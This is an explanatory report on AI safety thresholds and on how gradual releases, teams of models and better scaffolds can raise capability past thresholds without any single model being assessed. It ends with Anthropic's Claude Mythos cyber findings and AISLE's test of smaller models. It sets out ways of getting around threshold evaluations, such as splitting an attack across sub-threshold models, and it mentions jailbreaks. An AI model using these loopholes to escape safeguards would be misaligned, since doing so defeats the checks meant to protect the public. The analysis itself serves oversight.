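# AI Safety Thresholds and Gradually Improving, Distributed Systems

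## How threshold commitments work and what they measure

Developers and lawmakers set AI safety thresholds in advance to decide when an artificial intelligence system needs stronger precautions. Once a system reaches a threshold, its developer must add safeguards, notify an authority or stop work. A dozen AI companies had published policies of this kind by the end of 2025, and laws in the European Union and California now require some of the same steps. Most of these rules apply to one model at a time. But developers improve their models through small, frequent releases, and users connect models to tools, other models and agents (models set up to take actions over many steps). Dangerous abilities might therefore grow past a threshold without any single model crossing it.

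### An example commitment

Most company thresholds are if-then commitments. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024), a primer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the general pattern. If a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and if they are not ready, the developer delays release or further development.

His worked example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The condition, which he calls a tripwire, is a model's ability to coach a malicious person through making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his rough specification, the person has a college education but no relevant expertise, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and a better than 10 percent chance of success with the model's help.

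The promised response covers both ways the advice could get out. Users can "jailbreak" a model by finding patterns of dialogue that defeat its training to refuse, so the developer may offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice. Anyone who obtains the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, can train the refusals away, so the developer must also store the weights where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to get them. A developer who cannot do this should not deploy the model or even keep it.

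The hard part of a threshold commitment is testing whether a model meets the condition that triggers the response. Ideally, evaluators would give novices a laboratory and the model, and see whether they built the weapon more often than a control group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so evaluators use substitutes: laboratory tasks with a harmless organism, or trials in which a human expert plays the part of a future model over chat, which show where a novice most needs help. Most often they use question sets that are strictly easier than the real task. A model that fails these could hardly coach a weapon-maker, so the developer can leave the safeguards as they are. Passing shows little about whether the model could do so, and the developer then needs a harder test.

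*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes much the same procedure at Google DeepMind. Researchers define a capability threshold, map it to a measurable score on a set of tasks, and treat a low score as grounds for not adding mitigations. A model may do better with other prompts, more tools or further training, so Karnofsky wants testers to try hard to get its best performance. He also describes a buffer, where the response begins when scores suggest the tripwire is near.

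### From one policy to twelve

Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. That September Anthropic (2023), which develops the Claude models, released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In May 2024 sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "posed by a model or system" would be intolerable without mitigation, and to monitor how close their systems came to them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a system at all if no mitigation could keep its risks below the thresholds. Companies may base their thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which a system is used, as long as someone can assess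 whether a threshold has been breached.

At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Progress has been slow, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that nobody has yet published a single authoritative set.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve policies that companies had published as of December 2025. Nine contain capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Thresholds differ between companies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules on cyberattacks and finds that the same model could reach OpenAI's "High" level, which is defined by what a model can do, without reaching Google DeepMind's, which is defined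 by additional expected harm. Companies also tend to rely on private tests, so outsiders have trouble checking whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### Capability thresholds and compute thresholds

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, while a compute threshold describes how much calculation went into it, usually during training. The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that rate, reaching the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a week would take about 53,000 of these chips.

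Regulators count training compute because it correlates indirectly with risk, although a large training run is not dangerous in itself. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Lower loss tends to go with greater ability, and greater ability with greater risk. These correlations are all loose, and Heim and Koessler themselves call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Loss can fall smoothly while a particular ability appears suddenly, and risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself.

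A compute threshold is practical because a developer can estimate a model's training compute in advance from the planned model size and amount of data. The firm that supplies the chips can confirm the figure without seeing the model. Training with less compute to stay below the threshold generally makes the model somewhat less capable, whereas a developer might be able to lower a particular benchmark score without losing much capability. Compute also tracks spending, so a high threshold exempts most start-ups and university groups. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the computation for a training run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million, and for one of 10^26 FLOP about $70 million.

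For these reasons they want a compute threshold to serve as an initial filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny, with capability tests then determining which safeguards those models need. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise argues that compute should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. One could instead set a threshold directly on risk, as aviation regulators do with the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that companies mostly have not done this because AI has no comparable record of failures from which to estimate the probability. Capability thresholds are a compromise, since capability is more closely tied to harm than compute is and easier to measure than risk.

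Heim and Koessler would count only the compute used in pre-training, the large initial run, and leave out fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Fine-tuning usually adds about 1 percent to the total, and so many developers do it so often that recounting each time would be a heavy burden. But they also report that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute, so a model can become much more capable while its official compute count barely changes. They therefore propose repeating the capability tests periodically. Repeating them matters more now than it did in 2024, because gains increasingly come from work done after the initial training, including from letting a model compute for longer before it answers, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the second *International AI Safety Report*.

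### Why draw the line in advance

Karnofsky's main argument is political. People who expect dangerous models very soon and people who never expect them can sign the same commitment. It requires safeguards only when models become dangerous, so if they never do, the developer has paid for little more than some tests.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, which looks at how governments plan. Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and prepare for the most likely ones. Influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the resulting plans failed to anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. Forecasts about AI vary far more widely than forecasts about influenza ever did. A threshold partly avoids this problem because it fixes who acts and how "without needing to predict when".

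Setting thresholds in advance also gives developers time to prepare. Safeguards against biological or advanced cyber misuse may take a long time to develop, and the Frontier Model Forum argues that decisions about them become ad hoc without thresholds set beforehand. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic saying that its security and other safety teams had to step up hiring to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its next safety level. Most developers' models stay well below the thresholds, so those developers have to do little or nothing extra. A rule that put the same duties on every model would be simpler to write, but it would be much harder to justify.

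Some evidence suggests that the mechanism operates in practice. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold. The companies acted on uncertain results, which is how a buffer should work.

Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He is therefore not neutral on company policies, though he is frank about their weaknesses. He does not expect companies to keep voluntary promises when large commercial opportunities are at stake, and he thinks no test will ever fully rule out a dangerous ability. He also considers this kind of commitment a poor fit for risks that build up over many small incidents. Bengio and colleagues add that outside checks on compliance remain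 scarce and that it is uncertain how well the policies work.

Most of these doubts are about whether companies will keep their commitments and whether their tests are any good. Even if every company were honest and every test accurate, there would still be a problem with what gets tested.

### The unit of assessment

A threshold applies to a unit of assessment, which could be a model, a model with its tools, a deployment, a company or a whole network. Heim and Koessler use "model" for the weights and source code and "system" for everything beyond them, including calls to other models, but they note that there is no common distinction between the two terms. The Seoul text uses "model or system" almost throughout and leaves the choice to the signatories.

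Company practice falls somewhere in between. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, seven of the twelve policies commit to drawing out a model's full ability during testing. Testers typically do this by adding a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. Microsoft's framework mentions a multi-agent setup as one method. This is a strength, and the criticism that evaluators only question a bare chatbot applies to few large developers. But the score is still recorded as a property of the one model under test, and the scaffold is there to help that model show what it can do.

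An aggregation loophole arises when assessors evaluate parts or steps one at a time and nobody assesses their combined effect. When the unit of assessment is a single model, this can happen over time, as small improvements accumulate, or across a set of models that work together. These two cases need quite different fixes.

### Improvement in small steps

Full assessments are slow and expensive, so companies do not repeat them for every release. They use a rule that is easier to check to decide when the next one is due. For example, a rule might require a full assessment when a model is four times better than some baseline, and a developer might put out ten releases, each 1.3 times better than the one before.

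| Release | Gain over the previous release | Gain over the model assessed before the series began |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 3 | 1.3-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 5 | 1.3-fold | 3.7-fold |
| 6 | 1.3-fold | 4.8-fold |
| 10 | 1.3-fold | 13.8-fold |

If the baseline is the previous release, steps smaller than the trigger never require a full assessment. The tenth release is then 13.8 times above the last model evaluators examined, and the developer has broken no rule. If the baseline is the last fully assessed model, the sixth release triggers an assessment at 4.8-fold. The sixth then becomes the new baseline, so the tenth stands at only 2.9-fold. With this baseline, steps of size *g* reach a trigger of size *k* after ln *k* / ln *g* releases, rounded up. Smaller steps delay the assessment (at 1.1-fold it comes with the fifteenth release) but cannot avoid it.

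Even with the better baseline, the fifth release goes out without a full assessment, at 3.7 times the level anyone has examined. That is acceptable only if the last assessment left more than a 4-fold margin between the model and a dangerous level. The buffer and the trigger have to fit each other, and a policy that sets only one doesn't really determine how much risk it allows.

A trigger such as "four times better" also depends on how improvement is measured. Anthropic's version 2.2 used effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Gains from fine-tuning and better scaffolds are difficult to convert into effective compute, so some companies also test on a schedule. According to METR's catalogue, Naver of South Korea aims to evaluate its systems every quarter, and sooner after a sixfold rise in performance, while Microsoft runs a first round of tests on its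 covered models at least every six months. Scheduled tests catch gains that the multiplier misses, but gains made between tests can go undetected until the next one, and these may be large when progress is fast.

Gradual progress is otherwise helpful. Shah and colleagues state that their whole approach assumes general ability will not make large jumps while the inputs to it grow gradually, so developers can see a threshold coming and prepare. Ten 1.3-fold steps are the kind of progress they hope for. The loophole comes from how that progress is counted, and keeping a running total from a fixed baseline mostly closes it.

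### Ability that belongs to a set

A running total does not help when the ability belongs to several models together. Under the usual rule, an assessor compares the highest score of any single model with the threshold *T*, but the danger depends on how the whole set scores when the models work as a team. The set can therefore score above *T* and have the dangerous ability while every model in it scores below *T*, even if none of them has changed since its last test.

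Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen. Anterola and colleagues model a cyberattack as a chain of phases that must all succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each phase. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has two phases, breaking in and then moving through the network. Model A succeeds at the break-in 90 percent of the time and at the movement 10 percent, and model B has the opposite profile. Either model alone completes the attack 9 percent of the time. If an operator uses A for the break-in and B for the movement, the attack succeeds 81 percent of the time. With the threshold *T* at 50 percent, each model would pass as safe even though the pair is well above it.

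Copies of a single model can have a similar effect where one success is enough. If an agent has a one-in-five chance of succeeding on each attempt, ten independent attempts have an 89 percent chance of producing at least one success. Both calculations overstate the group's advantage, because real attempts tend to fail for the same reasons and a handover between models loses information or introduces errors. Experiments are needed to measure how much groups gain in practice.

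An evaluator can easily account for the ten copies by giving the model ten tries. The pair is harder to test because whoever tests A has to know that B exists and think of combining them, and twenty models already allow more than a million combinations. A compute threshold doesn't help either, because each model's training compute is counted separately and combining the models afterwards doesn't raise either total.

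A and B may also have different owners. Shah and colleagues set aside what they call structural risks, which are harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems that nobody could have prevented just by fixing one of them. They write that such risks often require new norms or institutions, which are hard for a single developer to supply. A criminal who directs A and B is committing ordinary misuse, so this case is not squarely a structural risk, and better safeguards on either model might stop the attack. But threshold commitments require those safeguards only once a model crosses its threshold, and A's developer can test A thoroughly but may have no more access to B than any customer has.

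## When a group of AI systems can do more than its best member

Composition, the joining of models, tools or agents to work on a task together, weakens a single-model threshold only if it adds ability. It can add a great deal or nothing, and on some tasks a team does far worse than one of its members would alone.

### Three specialists and a generalist

The earlier example of two models splitting a cyberattack ignored more rounded models and the losses from hand-offs. To include both, suppose a task requires three skills in sequence, with a specialist model for each. A specialist succeeds at its own skill 90 percent of the time and at each of the others 10 percent of the time. Working alone, it completes the task in 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.9 percent, of attempts. If each specialist does only the step it is good at, the team completes the task in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent, of attempts.

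The work changes hands twice. If each hand-off succeeds 95 percent of the time, the team's success rate drops to 66 percent, still about seventy times that of a specialist working alone. An attempt has the same three steps whoever performs them, so the team's higher rate doesn't come from extra work. A lone specialist would need about 120 independent attempts to have the same chance of succeeding at least once.

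A generalist that succeeds 90 percent of the time at each of the three skills finishes 73 percent of its attempts alone. Working in a team doesn't improve that rate, and imperfect hand-offs lower it slightly. Real models fall somewhere between this generalist and a pure specialist. The table below keeps each specialist at 90 percent in its own skill and varies its success at the other two.

| Success at each weaker skill | One specialist alone | Team, with hand-offs | Team relative to one specialist |
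|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 66% | 73 times |
| 30% | 8.1% | 66% | 8.1 times |
| 60% | 32% | 66% | 2.0 times |
| 80% | 58% | 66% | 1.1 times |
| 90% | 73% | 66% | 0.9 times |

A group can outperform its best member when its members have uneven abilities, and this advantage disappears as they become more rounded. The leading commercial models are all broad generalists, so teams of them probably belong nearer the bottom of the table than the top. Small models trained for one narrow job could belong nearer the top. Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt had already reported in 2024 that people could misuse a combination of models even when each was safe alone.

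### Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

Spera (2026) turned the same idea into a theorem in *Safety is Non-Compositional*. Spera represents an AI system as a set of capabilities, with rules for what they lead to.

The usual way to draw such rules is a graph, with an arrow from capability *u* to capability *v* wherever having *u* is enough to get *v*. Such a graph cannot show that something requires two capabilities at once. Spera's running example is an agent that books a trip to Paris, where booking the flight requires both a price comparison and a visa check. An arrow from price comparison to booking would mean that the agent could book without checking visas. An arrow from the visa check would mean that it could book without comparing prices, and with neither arrow it could not book. One can add an artificial node for "has both", but Spera objects that having both is not itself a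 capability of the system.

A graph in which each arrow leads from one capability to another makes testing each agent separately look sufficient. Anything that agents' pooled capabilities can reach in such a graph lies at the end of a chain that starts from one capability, and the agent that contributed that capability could have followed the chain alone. If dependencies really worked this way, two agents that were each unable to do something forbidden could never do it together.

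Spera therefore uses rules with several conditions, written {*u*₁, *u*₂} → *v*, which means that a system with every capability on the left gains the one on the right. (Together, these rules form a directed hypergraph.) To find everything a system can do, one starts with the set *A* of capabilities it has, applies each rule whose left-side capabilities are all in the set, adds the results, and repeats until nothing new appears. The final set is the closure of *A*, or cl(*A*). A system counts as safe if its closure contains nothing from a list of forbidden capabilities.

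The theorem is that two sets can be safe separately and unsafe when pooled. The proof needs only three capabilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and a forbidden *f*, and the single rule {*u*₁, *u*₂} → *f*:

- cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁}, which is safe.
- cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂}, which is safe.
- cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}, which is unsafe.

So when a dangerous ability requires several capabilities together, checking each component separately cannot guarantee that the whole system is safe, however careful each check is. Spera acknowledges that this result takes little mathematics and that security researchers have studied attacks built from combined permissions for decades. The theorem shows that a combination of safe parts can be unsafe, but it gives no reason to think that most such combinations are.

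The theorem also rests on generous assumptions: a capability, once gained, stays available; a combined system has every capability of every member; and a rule always works when its conditions hold. For the three specialists, this means rounding 90 percent up to certainty and 10 percent down to zero, and treating every hand-off as perfect. Under these assumptions, a team can never do less than its members. Real teams often do less, so the theorem can't predict how a particular team will perform.

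Spera looked at how often joint requirements occur in practice. Of 900 records of agents using several tools, drawn from two public collections, 42.6 percent contained at least one step that depended on two or more capabilities together. Much of the labelling relied on an automatic rule, and two people checked the labels by hand for a tenth of the records. Results from two further collections are still pending. The tasks were ordinary, so the figure suggests that joint requirements are common in tool use but is not direct evidence about weapons or cyberattacks.

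Given a full list of rules, a computer could easily check a pool of agents, because the time needed to work out the closure is roughly proportional to the size of the list. Spera, who has a provisional patent on the method, proposes this kind of check. Writing the list is difficult because its author would have to know in advance which combinations of skills are enough for, say, a successful attack on a power grid. The author would also have to decide whether each model "has" a skill at which it succeeds, for example, 40 percent of the time.

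### Teams and single agents on equal budgets

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared single AI agents with teams of agents on six sets of tasks. The revised version, from 2026, covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a task set, a model and a way of organising the agents. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

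Earlier comparisons often gave teams more computation than the single agents they beat. Kim and colleagues held the tools and prompts constant and matched the total number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) at an average of 4,800 per trial. A team had to divide that budget among its members and use part of it for their messages to one another.

The teams were organised in four ways. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. A centralised team has a lead agent that divides up the work and checks the other agents' work. In a decentralised team, the agents debate in rounds until they reach a consensus. A hybrid team has a lead agent but also lets the others talk to each other directly. The results varied greatly with the task.

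| Task set | Single agent's success | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
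| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

The gains and losses are relative to the single agent, so +80.8 percent in finance means a rise from 34.9 percent of tasks to 63.1 percent. The average change across all the teams and task sets was −0.3 percent, because large gains and large losses nearly cancelled out.

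The agents' records suggest that a team helps when a task splits into parts that separate agents can work on at the same time. For a financial question about a merger, one agent can read the news, another the company's official filings, and a third can look into the effect on operations. A single agent has to work through these in turn and tends not to get far into any of them. Making a stone wall in Minecraft involves looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the wall, which a single agent did in three turns. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, though neither job needed a separate agent, and it used up its budget on messages.

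Copies of a generalist can help each other when dividing the work makes each part easier. The finance teams were made up of copies of one model, and an agent with one line of research could follow it further than an agent with three. In the worked example, by contrast, a generalist gains nothing from working with its equals, because its success rate at each step stays at 90 percent however much else it has to do.

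Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded at more than about 45 percent of tasks. This fits the table of specialists above, where the team's advantage shrinks as the lone model improves. The exact figure is less certain than the pattern. The 45 percent rule was right for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set on the two task sets added in the revision, but each set had only 20 tasks. The regression term used to calculate the figure also becomes uncertain after accounting for the results coming from only six task sets. In the office tasks, decentralised teams still did slightly better than single agents that succeeded 63 percent of the time.

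Errors can also make a team do worse than a single agent. Kim and colleagues found that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. Their measure uses the text the agents produced to estimate how much extra work came from coordination failures. The difference in failure rates was much smaller, with independent teams failing at 63 percent of tasks overall and single agents at 53 percent. Teams with a lead agent or a round of debate did about as well as single agents, so some kind of checking between agents seems to prevent most of the extra failures.

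Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict how well a given setup of agents will perform, based on the ability of the underlying AI model, the number of tools, the number of agents and several measures of coordination. For new cases, it identified the best way to organise the agents 87 percent of the time. But it explained only about 37 percent of the variation in performance, and its predictions of success rates were poor for a kind of task that wasn't in the data used to fit it. Someone assessing whether a set of models is dangerous therefore can't yet calculate the team's score from how each model scores on its own, and has to test the team.

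The experiments most relevant to the worry about thresholds are those that mix different models. In 13 mixed teams on web research, the centralised teams scored on average 12.6 percentage points below comparable teams made up entirely of the stronger model. The decentralised ones scored 2 points above, mostly because of their stronger member. So adding a weaker generalist to a stronger one usually didn't help. Anthropic's models were an exception: a weak lead agent directing strong ones scored 42 percent, while a team of only strong models scored 32 percent. But the models in these teams differed mainly in general ability. Kim and colleagues list teams of specialised models as future work, so they have not tested the case with the largest theoretical gain, in which three models each cover the others' weaknesses.

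### Larger budgets

Fixing the token budget is the right way to isolate the effect of organisation, but it is a less natural way to measure what a team could do for someone willing to pay for more tokens. A budget of 4,800 tokens is also very small for an agent that reads web pages or code.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes a product without that limit. A lead agent plans the research and creates several subagents, which search in parallel and send back condensed findings. On Anthropic's internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and the smaller, weaker Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2 percent. In one example, the task was to identify all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answer by dividing the work among subagents, while the single agent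 searched one step at a time and did not find it.

Anthropic attributes most of the gain to the team's greater use of tokens. Single agents used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and teams used about fifteen times as many, nearly four times the single-agent figure. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. The difference in token use explains much of the gap between Anthropic's 90 percent gain and the 9 percent that Kim and colleagues found for web research with equal token budgets, although the tests and models also differed.

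Even if tokens explain the gain, an evaluator in 2025 could reproduce it only up to a point by giving one agent a larger budget. A model can attend to only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. Anthropic's lead agent had to save its plan separately because the system cut off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. Each subagent had its own window, so splitting the work let the system use more tokens than could fit in one agent's window.

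Adding more agents does not help indefinitely. Early versions of Anthropic's system created as many as 50 subagents for simple questions, and vague instructions led several of them to run the same search. Kim and colleagues, who tried up to nine agents, found that teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams building applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents, and total use kept rising as more joined. However, a team that uses fewer tokens per agent is not necessarily more capable.

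Teams of agents can also perform well on modest hardware. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a competition entry built on an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to run on four graphics processors without internet access. On the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark's puzzles, several agents separately wrote and tested candidate programs, and another agent inspected and revised their solutions. The system scored 87.22 percent within a twelve-hour limit. Frieder credits many complementary choices in design, training and inference, so teamwork alone doesn't explain the score.

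### One model in two setups

The software that carries information from one step to the next can matter more than whether a model works in a team, and it can matter even for a single agent.

The clearest case is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. People can solve all of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes results from ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one.

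ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two setups in discussing an earlier version of the model. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains usable. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7 percent with the standard setup, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9 percent with the adapted one, at about $19,000, so spending more tokens cannot explain the higher score. When ARC Prize set the model to reason only briefly, the scores were 17.5 and 98.0 percent. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch, so the cost figures may be less settled than the scores.

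Other models show a similar jump. The news site The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent in the official setup because the setup discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of keeping that reasoning. Claude Opus 5 officially scored 30.16 percent, but Strands Agents, which publishes open-source software for building agents, reports that the model scored 99.95 percent with that software.

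The software that Constantin's title credits with the score can't play the games without a model, so the score belongs to both together. ARC Prize has good reason to keep a standard setup, since it allows a fair comparison between developers, and it now publishes results from both the standard and adapted setups. A safety assessor needs the adapted result. Suppose a test of some dangerous ability behaved like ARC-AGI-3 and the threshold was 80 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra would be below the threshold in the standard setup and well above it in the adapted one, with the same weights and training compute.

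A careful developer should catch a difference like OpenAI's, because it knows its own settings. The Strands result is harder to plan for because outsiders wrote the software and anyone can download it. Even if a developer tests a model with the best software available at the time, someone else can publish something better a month later.

### Whether stronger models will close the gap

A sceptic can accept all of these results and still think that groups of models are a minor problem for thresholds. Coordination adds many steps. In the experiments of Kim and colleagues, a single agent took 7 turns on average, a centralised team 28 and a hybrid team 44. Mistakes also compound, and Anthropic reports that one failed step can send agents in an entirely different direction. Meanwhile, single models keep improving. Techniques for condensing a long conversation now let one model continue work that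 in 2025 might have required several agents, each with its own context window. On this view, a team may reach a dangerous level a little early, but a single model will soon cross the same threshold and the usual safeguards will apply.

This argument has considerable merit, but the 45 percent ceiling supports it less than it might seem. The ceiling applies to tasks that one model already does fairly well, while a sub-threshold model by definition does poorly at the dangerous task. Karnofsky's tripwire for weapons was only 10 percent, and models approaching a threshold like that are in the range where a team could help. But the help may be small. In web research and command-line work, single agents also started well below 45 percent, and the best teams gained only 9 and 2 percent, respectively.

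Whether the dangerous task can be divided into parts matters more. A cyberattack in which each phase depends on the one before somewhat resembles crafting in Minecraft, where every team did worse than a single agent. Searching a large body of code for flaws is more like financial research, since different agents can read different files, and the security company AISLE has built a bug-finding pipeline around that kind of work. Google DeepMind researchers have written about "patchwork AGI", meaning general ability spread over a network of specialised agents, and they assume that many important tasks can be divided. The controlled experiments tested everyday work, so they do not settle this.

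Which remedy is adequate also depends on the size of the gain. If teams of general-purpose models gained at most two- or threefold, a buffer of that size below the threshold could cover the gain, and nobody would have to test every possible team. The largest gain in the equal-budget experiments was about 2.6-fold, when Google's models went from 28 percent alone to 74 percent in centralised teams on the finance tasks. Better software around one model has produced larger jumps, 3.3-fold for Claude Opus 5 and 5.6-fold for GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting. A buffer large enough to cover those jumps would require safeguards for many models that are not dangerous, and no practical buffer could cover a seventyfold gain like that of the three specialists.

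## AISLE's test of small models on bugs found by Claude Mythos

In April 2026, people publicly disagreed about whether a company could keep AI's dangerous ability to find security flaws in software from spreading by withholding one model.

The dispute centered on the difference between a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software, and an exploit, which is a working method of taking advantage of that flaw. The research group Epoch AI points out that an attacker needs to find the flaw and then build the exploit.

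### Why Anthropic restricted the model

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. It gave access to a group of partners, called Project Glasswing, to find and fix flaws in critical software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains the decision. The model had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, and more than 99 percent of the vulnerabilities it found were still unfixed. Anthropic expected similar models to become widely available and wanted defenders to have a head start.

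Anthropic worried most about exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview could turn vulnerabilities into the building blocks of an attack and combine them into a complete one. On a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, found in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model improved somewhat on standard hacking puzzles and significantly on simulated attacks with many steps.

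Anthropic's demonstration already used many agents. Claude first rated each of a program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain a flaw. Separate agents then examined one file each, starting with the highest-rated, and could run the program to check suspected flaws. A final agent judged whether each reported flaw was real and important. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and found several dozen flaws, including one that was 27 years old.

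### The first test

AISLE published a reply within two days. The company sells an AI system that finds and fixes software flaws, so it stood to gain if customers believed they could do without Mythos. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Fort, extracted the relevant code for two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased and sent it to eight cheaper models. Each model got a single request, with no tools and no way to run code.

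The main example was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, which Mythos Preview had found and exploited without human help. All eight models detected it. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters (learned numbers) at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. The eight also included a large model, DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters in total.

The models were much less consistent on the other tasks. Analyzing the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw requires some careful reasoning about arithmetic, and AISLE graded the models' answers from A+ to F. AISLE also tested the models on a short sample of harmless code that resembles a textbook vulnerability.

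| Model | FreeBSD flaw | Corrected FreeBSD code judged safe | OpenBSD flaw (AISLE's grade) | Harmless sample judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | Found | 3 of 3 runs | A+ | No |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Found | 0 of 3 | C | Yes |
| Kimi K2 | Found | 0 of 3 | A− | Yes |
| DeepSeek R1 | Found | 0 of 3 | B− | Yes |
| Qwen3 32B | Found | 2 of 3 | F | In 3 of 4 runs |
| Codestral 2508 | Found | 1 of 3 | D | No |
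| Gemma 4 31B | Found | 0 of 1 | B+ | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Found | Not tested | C+ | No |

No model performed best on every test. GPT-OSS-120b explained the OpenBSD flaw completely and proposed nearly the same fix that OpenBSD adopted, but it misread the harmless sample, which the much smaller GPT-OSS-20b got right. Several large commercial models also misread that sample, although AISLE first ran this test in May 2025 and newer Claude models pass it. Fort calls this unevenness a jagged frontier and concludes that the advantage in AI security work comes from the system around the model.

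### Objections to the first test

The most obvious objection is that AISLE had already done the searching. Mythos Preview started from a whole program, whereas the smaller models were given only the few relevant lines, often with a hint about what to consider. Fort acknowledges that this makes the scores an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search. He replies that a good scaffold narrows the search in much the same way, as Anthropic's ranking of files did.

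Other companies tried setups closer to Anthropic's and got conflicting results. Semgrep, which makes code-scanning products, gave several models, including Claude Opus 4.6, the right files and a set of tools and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None found either flaw. Vidoc Security used an open-source coding agent instead, and The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs while GPT-5.4 missed it every time.

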